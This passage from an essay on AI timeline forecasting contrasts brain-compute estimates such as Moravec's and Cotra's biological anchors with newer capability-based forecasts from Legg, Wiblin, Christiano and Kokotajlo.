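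Even so, success at mathematics can't show that the low estimates hold for everything the brain does. In 1998, Moravec estimated that imitating a person's whole behaviour takes 10^14 instructions a second, but noted that a person doing arithmetic by hand is slower than a computer doing one instruction a second. The computing power needed to match a brain therefore depends heavily on the task. Brains may be badly suited to tasks that people find hard, such as long proofs, in which case a machine can match people at them with little computing power.

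The AI of 2026 supports a limited version of the low estimates. Much intellectual work, including skilled programming, takes no more than about 10^15 FLOP/s and a few terabytes of memory. We won't know whether this is true of all intellectual work until a machine can do the rest.

### What current forecasts rest on

Legg's forecast has hardly changed in seventeen years. He now speaks of "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave even odds of this by 2028, with full AGI, which would include feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Both definitions are based on what a system can do, not on how its hardware compares with a brain.

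Wiblin gave the fullest account of the evidence behind his own forecast. In July 2026, he thought that AI might plausibly do all AI research by itself in 2028, but that this could also take until the mid-2030s. He considered seven kinds of evidence, none of which involves the brain: AI companies' revenue, METR's time horizons, a combined index of test scores, Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, attempts to run businesses, a mathematical discovery, and the cost of long reasoning. Together they brought his expected date forward by about a year. Christiano also argued from trends in AI, writing in March that they were consistent with timelines of one to four years.

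Cotra's model still influences forecasts, but mostly through the part that tracks the growth of compute. According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, praised her framework but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate of how much compute AGI would take. Crox's rerun, which gives a date of 2030, is the main current forecast that still includes a figure for the brain, and that figure has little effect on the date.

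The remaining disagreements are about questions that knowing the brain's exact FLOP/s would not answer. Wiblin lists four that divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it in 15 to 25 years: how many different skills an AI needs before it can improve itself, whether current methods miss some essential ability, how much training on checkable tasks helps with messy ones, and how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow down automated research.
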